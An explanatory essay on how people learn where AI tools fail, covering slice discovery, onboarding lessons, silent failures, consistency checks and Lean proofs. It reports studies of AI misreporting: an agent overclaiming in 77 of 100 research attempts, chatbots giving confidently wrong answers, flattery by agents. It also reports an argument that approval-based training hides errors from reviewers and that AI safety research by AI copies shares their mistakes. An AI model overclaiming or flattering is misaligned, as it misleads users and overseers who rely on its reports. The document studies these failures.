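*Slice discovery* automates part of this work by searching for slices, groups of cases with something in common, where a program does badly. The algorithm takes test cases with known answers, turns each into an *embedding* (a list of numbers that places similar cases close together), and looks for clusters with many errors. A person then examines each cluster and describes what its cases share, such as "stop signs in snow".

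Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people get these descriptions right. Fifteen participants saw 40 slices from two leading algorithms, along with random sets of errors for comparison, and wrote down where they thought an object-recognition program failed. The researchers checked 180 such descriptions against new photographs. They measured the gap

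gap = accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on those that fit the description

and counted a description as correct if the gap exceeded a set threshold. If the program recognised 70% of stop signs overall but only 33% of those in snow, the gap would be 37 points.

Participants were more often correct when they saw slices from the algorithms than random errors. But different people often described the same slice differently, and a description that fitted most photographs in a slice was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted few. A slice contains mainly errors, so it doesn't show how many similar cases the program got right. Twenty missed stop signs might all be in snow, but if the program recognised another 180 snowy stop signs, it is right 90% of the time in snow, and a user who learned to distrust it there would usually be wrong to override it.

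Newer methods try to make slices easier to describe and to find them with less human labour. *CB-SLICE* (2026) builds slices from concepts that already have names. It produces small, uniform slices, even if that splits a broad failure region into several, because failures in a broad region can have different causes. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduces the labour by having an algorithm propose errors that may belong together, which a person then confirms or rejects. In tests on a program that detects toxic comments, this achieved competitive accuracy on several slices with 2 to 10% of the available labels.

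All these methods can find only failures that the test cases contain. *GH-ESD* (2025) warns that statistics alone may miss kinds of failure that are under-represented in the data, and suggests adding human reasoning and specialist knowledge. *ProbeLLM* (2026) instead generates new questions for language models from existing tests, then clusters the wrong answers. Among the models it examined, those with higher average error rates also tended to have more clusters of failures (a correlation of 0.86). Because a search selected questions that were likely to cause mistakes, these error rates don't indicate how often the models fail in daily use.

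### Predicting failure from a profile of capabilities

Capability profiling is meant to predict where a system will fail on untested tasks. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) began with 18 capabilities, such as working memory and cognitive flexibility. They had two language models rate how much of each capability a test question requires, from 0 (none) to 5 (very high). They dropped two capabilities because the models' ratings differed too much, and merged the other 16 into eight groups because questions that demanded one capability often demanded several others. The final collection had 19,535 questions.

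A statistical model then estimates the system's level *c* on each capability from the questions it got right and wrong. For a question that requires level *D* of that capability, the margin is

m = c − D.

The model combines a question's margins into one number *z*, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose a question requires level 2 of one capability and level 3 of another, and the system's levels are 4 and 2.5. The margins are 2 and −0.5. If strength in one capability fully makes up for weakness in another, *z* is their average, 0.75, and the system succeeds about 68% of the time. If the weakest capability decides the result, *z* is −0.5 and the chance is 38%. Prunty and colleagues use a formula that can be set anywhere between these two extremes. (This example leaves out a constant that the full model adds to *z*.)

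They profiled six AI systems this way and found larger differences between capabilities than between families of models. To relate the profiles to work, they asked 410 employees to choose the most important activities in their jobs and divide 100 points among the five capabilities each activity needed most. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its capability levels, weighted by those points. Prunty and colleagues stress that these scores allow comparisons but aren't probabilities of success, and that an organisation still has to run a pilot.

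Profiles have two weaknesses as a way to find failure regions. Few of the questions required level 4 of any merged capability, and none required level 5, so the test may not show where a very strong system starts to fail. Profiles are also too coarse to identify some regions. Researchers could sharply change KataGo's evaluation by altering one stone to break a loop. The positions before and after the change would probably get the same ratings for memory, planning and reasoning, so a profile would predict equal success on both. Someone still has to search for failures within the kinds of work a profile suggests.

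### Short descriptions beside each answer

The simplest way to teach a failure region is to tell users about it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, some participants worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers along with short warnings such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

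The researchers simulated the AI so that they could choose where it made errors. Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five in one failure region and one of five in the other. In the review task, the failure regions were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases.

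On reviews and birds, people with the warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone, but not on satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people with the warnings and people who saw only the AI's answers, which is the most important comparison because it isolates the effect of the warnings.

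The warnings helped most clearly in one of the bird regions, where the AI confused red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without warnings followed them and did worse than people working alone, while those with warnings did not. The warnings suited the bird task because participants could tell the two woodpeckers apart once they looked for themselves.

The warnings did not help on reviews in either region, probably because people are bad at telling fake reviews from truthful ones. Participants working alone were right only 56% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the warnings didn't make it clear enough what to do. On reviews with many exclamation marks, participants would have been right 80% of the time if they had reversed the AI's answer, but they did no better than without the warning.

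The interface also displayed the relevant warning whenever a case fell in a failure region, so participants never had to recognise the region themselves. A chess player who has read about fortresses has to recognise one without a prompt.

### Lessons built from a tool's errors

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, trained people to recognise regions. In an earlier study, Mozannar had asked participants to work out regions from examples and describe them. Only half did so accurately, and that half performed significantly better. The 2023 study therefore generated the descriptions automatically.

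The method begins by recording how people use the AI without any training. In the main task, 25 people judged whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light, with and without the AI's help. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar photographs where people would have done better by relying on the AI more or less than they did. A group could not be too small or too large, and the same choice, to rely on the AI or not, had to be better for most of its photographs.

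A language model wrote a description of the group from examples inside and outside it. The algorithm then searched for the example outside the group that best fitted the description and the example inside that fitted it worst, and the language model used both to revise the description. One description began as "highway during the night", and the model added that the road was uncongested after it was given a photograph of a busy city street. In a test on photographs of apples, the method produced "fruit" when the model was given only examples from the group and "apple" when it was also given examples from outside.

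Each lesson starts with one case. The learner judges it, sees the AI's answer, and finds out whether each was right. The lesson then describes the region the case belongs to, explains whether to rely on the AI there, and shows more examples. At the end, learners repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues assigned 50 people to each version of the traffic-light experiment, and each person judged 20 photographs. They ran a similar experiment with exam questions that GPT-3.5 had answered. All participants received basic information about the AI, including its overall accuracy.

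| Condition | Accuracy, traffic lights | Accuracy, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Same lessons, plus advice beside each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Advice beside each case, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Lessons without descriptions, regions from another algorithm | 80.4% | not tested |

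The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, a statistically significant but narrow result. The other versions' gains over the AI without lessons could have been due to chance. The shorter lessons in the last row used different regions and had no descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the full lessons helped.

The lessons made no difference on exam questions. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so people seldom had a better answer to replace its own. Its explanations also often expressed uncertainty, which already warned people about some mistakes. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the same pattern applies to stronger tools. When a tool is far better than its user, a lesson about its errors helps only if the user is better than the tool in the region where it fails, as amateurs are with KataGo's loops, or has another way to check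 its answers.

More recent work on language models also found that knowing where errors occur doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why earlier attempts to teach such failure patterns had fallen short. They found that teachable patterns did exist. In their user study, teaching helped people anticipate errors but didn't make them more accurate when working with the AI. They recommend measuring anticipation directly and finding better ways to discover patterns.

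### Warnings compared with experience

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, found that an introduction to an AI mattered less than the cases people saw. They showed each of 418 people in the UK 15 pictures of skin lesions, along with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Each person saw one of five sets of pictures, which differed in how often the AI was right. Participants received one of five introductions beforehand. One had no examples, three gave examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both, and the fifth also explained that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's answer.

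After each picture, participants rated their trust and estimated the prediction's accuracy. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the AI's actual performance. On average, the set of pictures explained about 31% of the variation in this distance for trust, and the introduction explained about 3% more. Only the warning about limitations had a reliable effect, and only on the ratings of individual cases. Calibration did not improve over the 15 pictures.

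The gap between 31% and 3% probably exaggerates the importance of experience. Suppose two people both rate their trust at 70%, and the AI is right on 10 of 15 pictures for one and 7 of 15 for the other. Their ratings are then about 3 and 23 points away from its actual performance. The set of pictures would therefore explain much of the distance even if nobody noticed how well the AI was doing. The two percentages were much closer for the trust ratings themselves, where the picture set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%.

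The study also didn't test teaching a failure region, because participants were warned only that small changes to a picture could alter the AI's answer, not which kinds of lesion it got wrong. They never learned the correct diagnosis, so they had little chance to improve with experience. The results do show that a general warning about a tool's limitations changes people's judgement only slightly.

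A different approach is to compare the person with the tool on each case. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, modelled the rules that each participant used to predict people's incomes, let the participant correct them, and used them to estimate how often that person would be right on similar cases. In an experiment with 293 people, methods that combined this estimate with the AI's chance of being right produced more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong. This approach needs software and a store of similar cases with known answers, so people can't apply it on their own as they can a description such as "a closed loop that isn't yet safe".

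### What makes a region teachable

A description needs to be short, since people learn simple error boundaries more easily, and it has to use features the user can see. "Fewer than 50 words" meets both requirements, but a cluster of embeddings doesn't until someone has described it in words and checked the description on new cases. Cabrera and colleagues add that descriptions should cover only common or serious failures, because people start to ignore frequent alerts.

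The description should also include a step the user can take to get a better answer than the tool's, such as counting a loop's liberties by hand. The warnings about fake reviews did not help people do this.

A worked case lets learners make the mistake and see the correction before they read the rule. It probably helps to add a similar case from outside the region, because in the apple test, examples from inside alone led to the overly broad description "fruit". The KataGo researchers' two positions, identical except for the stone that breaks the loop, make a good pair. A chess teacher could show a fortress beside a nearly identical position in which one pawn advance breaks through. Without the second position, students may learn to distrust the engine whenever the pawns are blocked.

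### Pooling what users find

One user may find only one example of a failure region, so communities collect examples. Chess players post fortresses on forums, where others test them on different engines and argue about whether they are really drawn. David Wu used loop positions that Go players had found online to extend KataGo's training. Structural biologists use databases such as DisProt to find where AlphaFold's confidence is misplaced.

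The public can also help find failures. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 contest that rewarded people for finding photographs that leading image-recognition programs misclassified. The organisers grouped the results into failure modes. They argue that ordinary test sets contain too few of the ambiguous pictures found in the real world. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* reports that deliberate searches of this kind have uncovered many unintended behaviours.

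Pooling works best when contributors use the same names for the same failures. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) argues that scattered research on these failures has made common patterns hard to notice, and it groups the findings in a collection meant to be kept up to date. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) applies a fixed list of failure patterns to AI systems that each attempt the same 100 research tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 overclaimed in 77 of its 100 attempts, and in 75 its conclusions did not match its method. A researcher who uses this model therefore knows to check its conclusions against the work it actually did.

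Reports that users volunteer are harder to interpret because they don't include the cases that went well. A forum may have 50 threads about an engine's mistakes in closed positions because the engine is weak there, or because many players like those positions and look at them closely. People also mostly report problems that stop their work. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analysed 705 user-reported failures of open-source language models and traced most reliability problems to the software environment, configuration and deployment rather than to flaws in the models.

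A failure report is more useful if it gives the exact case, the tool's version and settings, and how the contributor established the right answer. Whether an attack on KataGo works can depend on the number of visits, so a report that omits the visit count may describe a failure that other users can't reproduce. With these details, anyone can rerun the case after an update and check whether the warning still applies.

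## Failures that users do not notice

Communities can pool only the failures that someone has noticed. A *silent failure* is an error that gives the user no sign that anything is wrong. If all the failures in a region are silent, users may keep relying on the tool there for years.

Sometimes a failure stays hidden because users never learn the correct answer. A chess player who follows an engine's advice and draws usually can't find out whether another move would have won, because the position had too many pieces for a tablebase.

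Sometimes the correct answer becomes available too late for the user to connect it with the tool's answer. A laboratory may publish a protein's structure two years after a biologist relied on AlphaFold's prediction of it. By then the biologist may have moved to other work or forgotten which parts of the prediction looked doubtful.

In other cases the user checks the answer right away, but the check would give the same result whether the answer was right or wrong. With MAGE-A4 and RAD18, the first experiments would have supported a helix running in either direction.

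When correct answers become known only later, a user can save each of the tool's answers with the tool's version and confidence score, then compare the saved answers with the correct ones. If the correct answers never become known, or if this check is too weak, the user needs a different check.

### Adding visibility to the arithmetic

Let *visibility*, v, be the chance that a user notices a failure when it happens. If failures arrive independently and λ of them are expected in a year, the chance of noticing none all year is

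e^(−vλ).

With five failures expected and one in ten noticed, this is e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

| Share of failures noticed | Noticed per year, on average | Chance of noticing none all year | Average time to notice five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 0.7% | 1 year |
| Half | 2.5 | 8% | 2 years |
| One in ten | 0.5 | 61% | 10 years |
| One in fifty | 0.1 | 90% | 50 years |

Users observe only the failure rate multiplied by the visibility, the share of failures they notice. A tool that fails 50 times a year with a visibility of 2% looks the same to its user, on average, as one that fails once a year and is always noticed. The rule of three therefore becomes p ≈ 3/(vn), where v is the visibility and n is the number of cases. If a user notices one failure in ten, 3,000 cases without a noticed failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 1,000.

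Users also notice failures more often in some regions than in others, which distorts their idea of where a tool fails. Suppose a tool fails five times a year in one region, where the user notices 80% of failures, and 20 times a year in another, where the user notices 10%. The user sees four failures in the first region and two in the second, and so trusts the tool less in the first region, even though it fails less often there.

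People who use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps for a user, expect this kind of mismatch. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted complaints on Reddit into 23 kinds of failure. They then gave 73 experienced users written scenarios and asked how serious each failure was and how easily they would notice it. Users generally thought the more serious kinds would be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These are opinions about scenarios, so they don't show how often people notice each kind.

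The same study shows that people do not reliably recall the failures they have experienced. Before reading any scenarios, participants described a time when an agent had let them down, and their accounts covered only 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated that failure said they had experienced it. How often Reddit users complained about a failure was also almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it.

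### Conversations that end without a complaint

The largest body of evidence on how users respond to failures comes from chatbots. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, which were gathered between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their anonymised conversations. They labelled 62,557 of the conversations as failures. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, while 12% were visible failures and 9% were mixed.

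AI models did the labelling, because a person might need hours of research to judge a single technical conversation. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, first developed guidelines on 1,000 conversations under the researchers' supervision. Models then tagged each turn of a conversation with signals from a list of 63, such as the user expressing frustration. Next, the labelling model read a short report of those signals instead of the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether it was visible. The two models agreed on 94% of 10,000 conversations, compared with 86% when they judged the conversations directly. Opus 4.6 supplied the final labels.

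The 94% overstates how reliable the labels are. Both models read the same report, so their agreement partly shows that they interpreted one summary in the same way. They would probably also label a false statement as a success if they both believed it. Potts and Sudhof argue that their labelling models were much more capable than the ones in the conversations, which makes such mistakes less likely.

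The 79% is the share of failures that users did not mention, and some of those users had surely noticed the problem. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly without explanation. In 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so they never responded to the AI's answer. In longer conversations, the share of unmentioned failures fell to 50%. Two other common patterns are more likely to mislead people. In the "confidence trap" the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it, and in the "silent mismatch" it gives a plausible answer to a request the user didn't make.

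Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and can run the code. In other fields, a low complaint rate may mean that users can't recognise the errors.

To see whether the results held for newer models, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations with a single user message and had four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the same messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable because no user read the new answers. Opus 4.6 also labelled its own answers. The fall in the failure rate is therefore better supported than the claim that failures remain invisible. If users still noticed the same share of failures, they would notice less than a quarter as many as before and would learn about them more slowly.

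### Confident approval of faulty code

A laboratory experiment can measure what users miss, because the researchers know where the errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks and a comment explained why. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect that passed the checks. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

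Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of them had skipped checking. In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example or testing a cancelled charge did not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund did, because the total should have been zero.

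| What happened in the silent-defect tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the required checks and missed the defect | 6 |
| Participant added generic checks, such as rerunning the example, and missed it | 23 |
| Participant tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
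| Participant found and fixed it by testing a relevant requirement | 26 |
| Participant fixed it without a targeted test | 2 |

Participants were about as confident when they fixed the defect as when they didn't. Time spent was a better sign of success, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost a point more thorough on a five-point scale in the task where they succeeded. A user might therefore learn more by asking "did I check this more carefully than usual?" than by asking "am I sure?"

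Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so programming skill apparently helped more than familiarity with the tool.

Participants saw their results after the first three tasks. Their success on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%, because more of their checks tested the right thing, but their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain part of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

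The tasks were short, the researchers planted the defects, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. Success also varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average. Silent defects appeared in a third of the tasks, which is probably far more often than in ordinary work with a strong tool. The low-prevalence effect suggests that people would notice a smaller share of the defects if they were rarer.

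The value of a check depends on its *pass rate for wrong answers*, r, which is the chance that a wrong answer passes. Suppose that 10% of a tool's answers are wrong and that every right answer passes. After an answer passes, the chance that it is wrong is

0.1r/(0.1r + 0.9).

This is 10% when r is 1, because the check adds no information. It falls to about 5% when r is 0.5 and 1% when r is 0.1. For the refund defect, r was 1 for the required checks and 0 for the test with an equal refund. A participant who ran five checks with an r of 1 learned nothing about the defect but may have felt more certain.

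### Answers that contradict each other

Users who can't work out the right answer can still test whether a tool's answers are consistent with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes this for tools that outperform their human judges. A consistency check looks for violations of a rule that people can understand and that correct answers must obey. In their tests, a chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get better and then worse, which a record can't do. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

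A contradiction between two answers shows that at least one is wrong, though not which one. Counting contradictions also gives a minimum error rate. If 40 of 1,000 pairs of answers contradict each other, at least 40 of the 2,000 answers, or 2%, are wrong.

Consistency checks can't set an upper limit on a tool's error rate, because the tool can make the same mistake in both answers. If the colours of all the pieces in a fortress are swapped and the board is turned around, an engine that counts the stronger side's useless rook will still give that side a winning score, so this check misses nearly all fortress errors. Changing one stone to break a loop works much better on KataGo, because it removes the feature that causes the error. Choosing a check that reveals errors therefore requires some idea of why the tool fails, and a user without that idea can only try many checks.

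### Agreement between tools

Users who lack ground truth can also check one tool against another. Suppose two tools are each wrong in 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1 case in 10,000, and nearly every error produces a disagreement that the user can investigate. If the second tool repeats half of the first one's errors, both are wrong in 50 cases in 10,000. Half of the first tool's errors pass the check, so r is 0.5. Published accuracy figures give each tool's error rate but seldom show how many errors the tools share.

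Tools often make the same errors because they were built in related ways. Stockfish learned from positions that Leela's network had scored, so their agreement about a fortress is weaker evidence than agreement between independently trained engines. Several Go programs from different developers have lost to the same attack on cyclic groups, so a player who consults two of them about such a group may get the same wrong answer from both. A tablebase is a much better check on an engine because it doesn't rely on a learned evaluation.

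*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem for AI systems that do research. The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are concerned with plans to have AI agents study whether the next generation of AI is safe. Copies of one model have the same parameters, training data and training process, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers imagine ten papers that all conclude that a new model is safe. If, for illustration, each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading and the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%.

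A tool can also come to make the same errors as the person who checks it. Developers train many AI systems on human approval, which rewards answers that look right to a reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left after such training are mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If they are right, training can make a tool's failures harder to notice as well as less frequent. They support this with reasoning and examples from current models, but they did not measure how the visibility of failures changes during training. The argument applies less to AlphaFold and the game programs, which did not learn from human approval.

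### Expensive checks on a few cases

When a reliable check costs too much to use every time, a user can apply it to a random sample. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 predictions and can afford to test 300 of them. If the experiments confirm all 300, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 100 wrong predictions.

A sample of that size gives little information about a rare region. If 1 in 2,000 cases falls in a region, about five of the 10,000 predictions are in it, and there is only a 14% chance that the sample includes any of them. A user who suspects the region should test all of its predictions directly. The user can also test every contradiction and disagreement experimentally, but must keep those results separate from the random sample, because including them would make the tool look worse than it is.

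A random sample can also be used to estimate visibility, which ordinary experience can't. If 300 experiments reveal 12 errors and the user had already noticed three of them, visibility is about 25%, though the margin of error is wide with so few errors. Planting known errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, gives the same information with less work if the planted errors resemble the real ones.

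Sampling gives misleading results when the cases that people can check differ from the rest. Proteins that crystallise easily may also be the ones AlphaFold predicts well, in which case a sample of published structures would make AlphaFold look more reliable than it is.

### Formal proof and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has the strongest check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A person doesn't have to follow the proof, however long or strange it is. If the kernel accepts it, the stated theorem follows from the assumptions, and r is close to zero.

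On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

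OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts and said it had found the problems in an internal audit.

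The 17 corrections in 722 manuscripts (2.4%) don't give an error rate, because nobody had checked all the others. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he is concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which are more than half of the total. The successful Lean proofs are weak evidence that the rest are correct, because results that are easy to formalise may also be easier to get right. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help mathematicians see where it is weak.

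Papers without a formal proof need human reviewers, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that a major result typically takes months or years to review. Reviewers also have to understand the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The mathematician then asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". One of the two models is therefore wrong, but we can't tell which from their disagreement alone.

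A reader can still misunderstand what Lean's kernel has checked. Someone has to translate the claim from ordinary mathematics into the formal language, and the kernel doesn't check whether the translation is faithful. A theorem about all objects with two properties is automatically true if no object has both, so a mistake in a definition can make the formal theorem trivial even when the original claim is deep. An author can also add unproved assumptions, which Lean will list if the reader asks. The reader has to compare the formal statement with the claim and check the list of assumptions. This usually takes far less work than following the proof, but it requires someone who knows both the subject and Lean.

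In August 2026 OpenAI released ten other results, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the model that found the arguments also formalised them. This does not weaken the proofs, because Lean's kernel checks every step regardless of who wrote it. But a model that misread a problem may repeat the mistake when it translates the problem's statement into Lean.

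A Lean proof can also differ from the paper that accompanies it. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can probably rely on the Lean version to know that the theorem is true, but anyone who reuses a technique from the paper would be relying on steps that Lean has not checked.

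Even a faithful formal proof doesn't show that a result is new or important. Most questions people ask AlphaFold, a chatbot or a medical program have no formal version. Logic alone can't prove, for example, which shape a protein takes in a cell.

### Learning from parts and consequences

These limits lead to the general objection that people cannot learn where to distrust a system if nobody can check its answers. A user who never finds out which answers were wrong could not distinguish a system that fails on every easy question from one that fails on every hard question. More experience would not help, and might make the user complacent.

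This is right if users can't check anything, but they can usually check part of an answer or something that follows from it. A theorem about all whole numbers must hold for the first million, which a computer can often test quickly. One exception refutes the theorem, however hard its proof is to read. The user learns less if the test finds no exception, because a false theorem may fail only for much larger numbers, so its r may be close to 1.

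Checking part of an answer is a weak test of whether that answer is right. If a proof of 200 steps has one wrong step, an expert who checks 20 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it, so finding no error is not enough reason to accept the proof. But over 100 such faulty proofs, the expert would find about ten errors and could see whether they had something in common, such as a sign lost in the same kind of calculation. A user can therefore learn where a system tends to fail even if they cannot tell whether most of its answers are right.

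The reply works only for errors that show up in the parts people can check. Bowkis and colleagues discuss methods that split a hard judgement into easier pieces for people to assess. They warn that experts will still disagree about some pieces, such as how much one experiment reveals about a different situation. Combining the pieces can also go wrong if their errors are related. An expert who can check the system's calculations but not its premises would learn to distrust the calculations and might keep trusting the premises, even if the premises fail more often.

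Users can also practise on cases where someone knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing checking methods on tasks that a specialist can judge but a non-specialist can't, and on research finished after the AI's training data ended. A non-specialist could work with the system on such tasks, try to spot its errors and then compare their judgments with the specialist's. What they learn will carry over to uncheckable questions only if the system fails there in similar ways, and nobody can test that directly.

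Waiting for consequences to reveal an error is also sometimes too dangerous. In most fields, later experiments expose wrong ideas and scientists correct them. But if evaluators wrongly judge an AI system safe to release, the first clear sign of their error might be the harm they were supposed to rule out.
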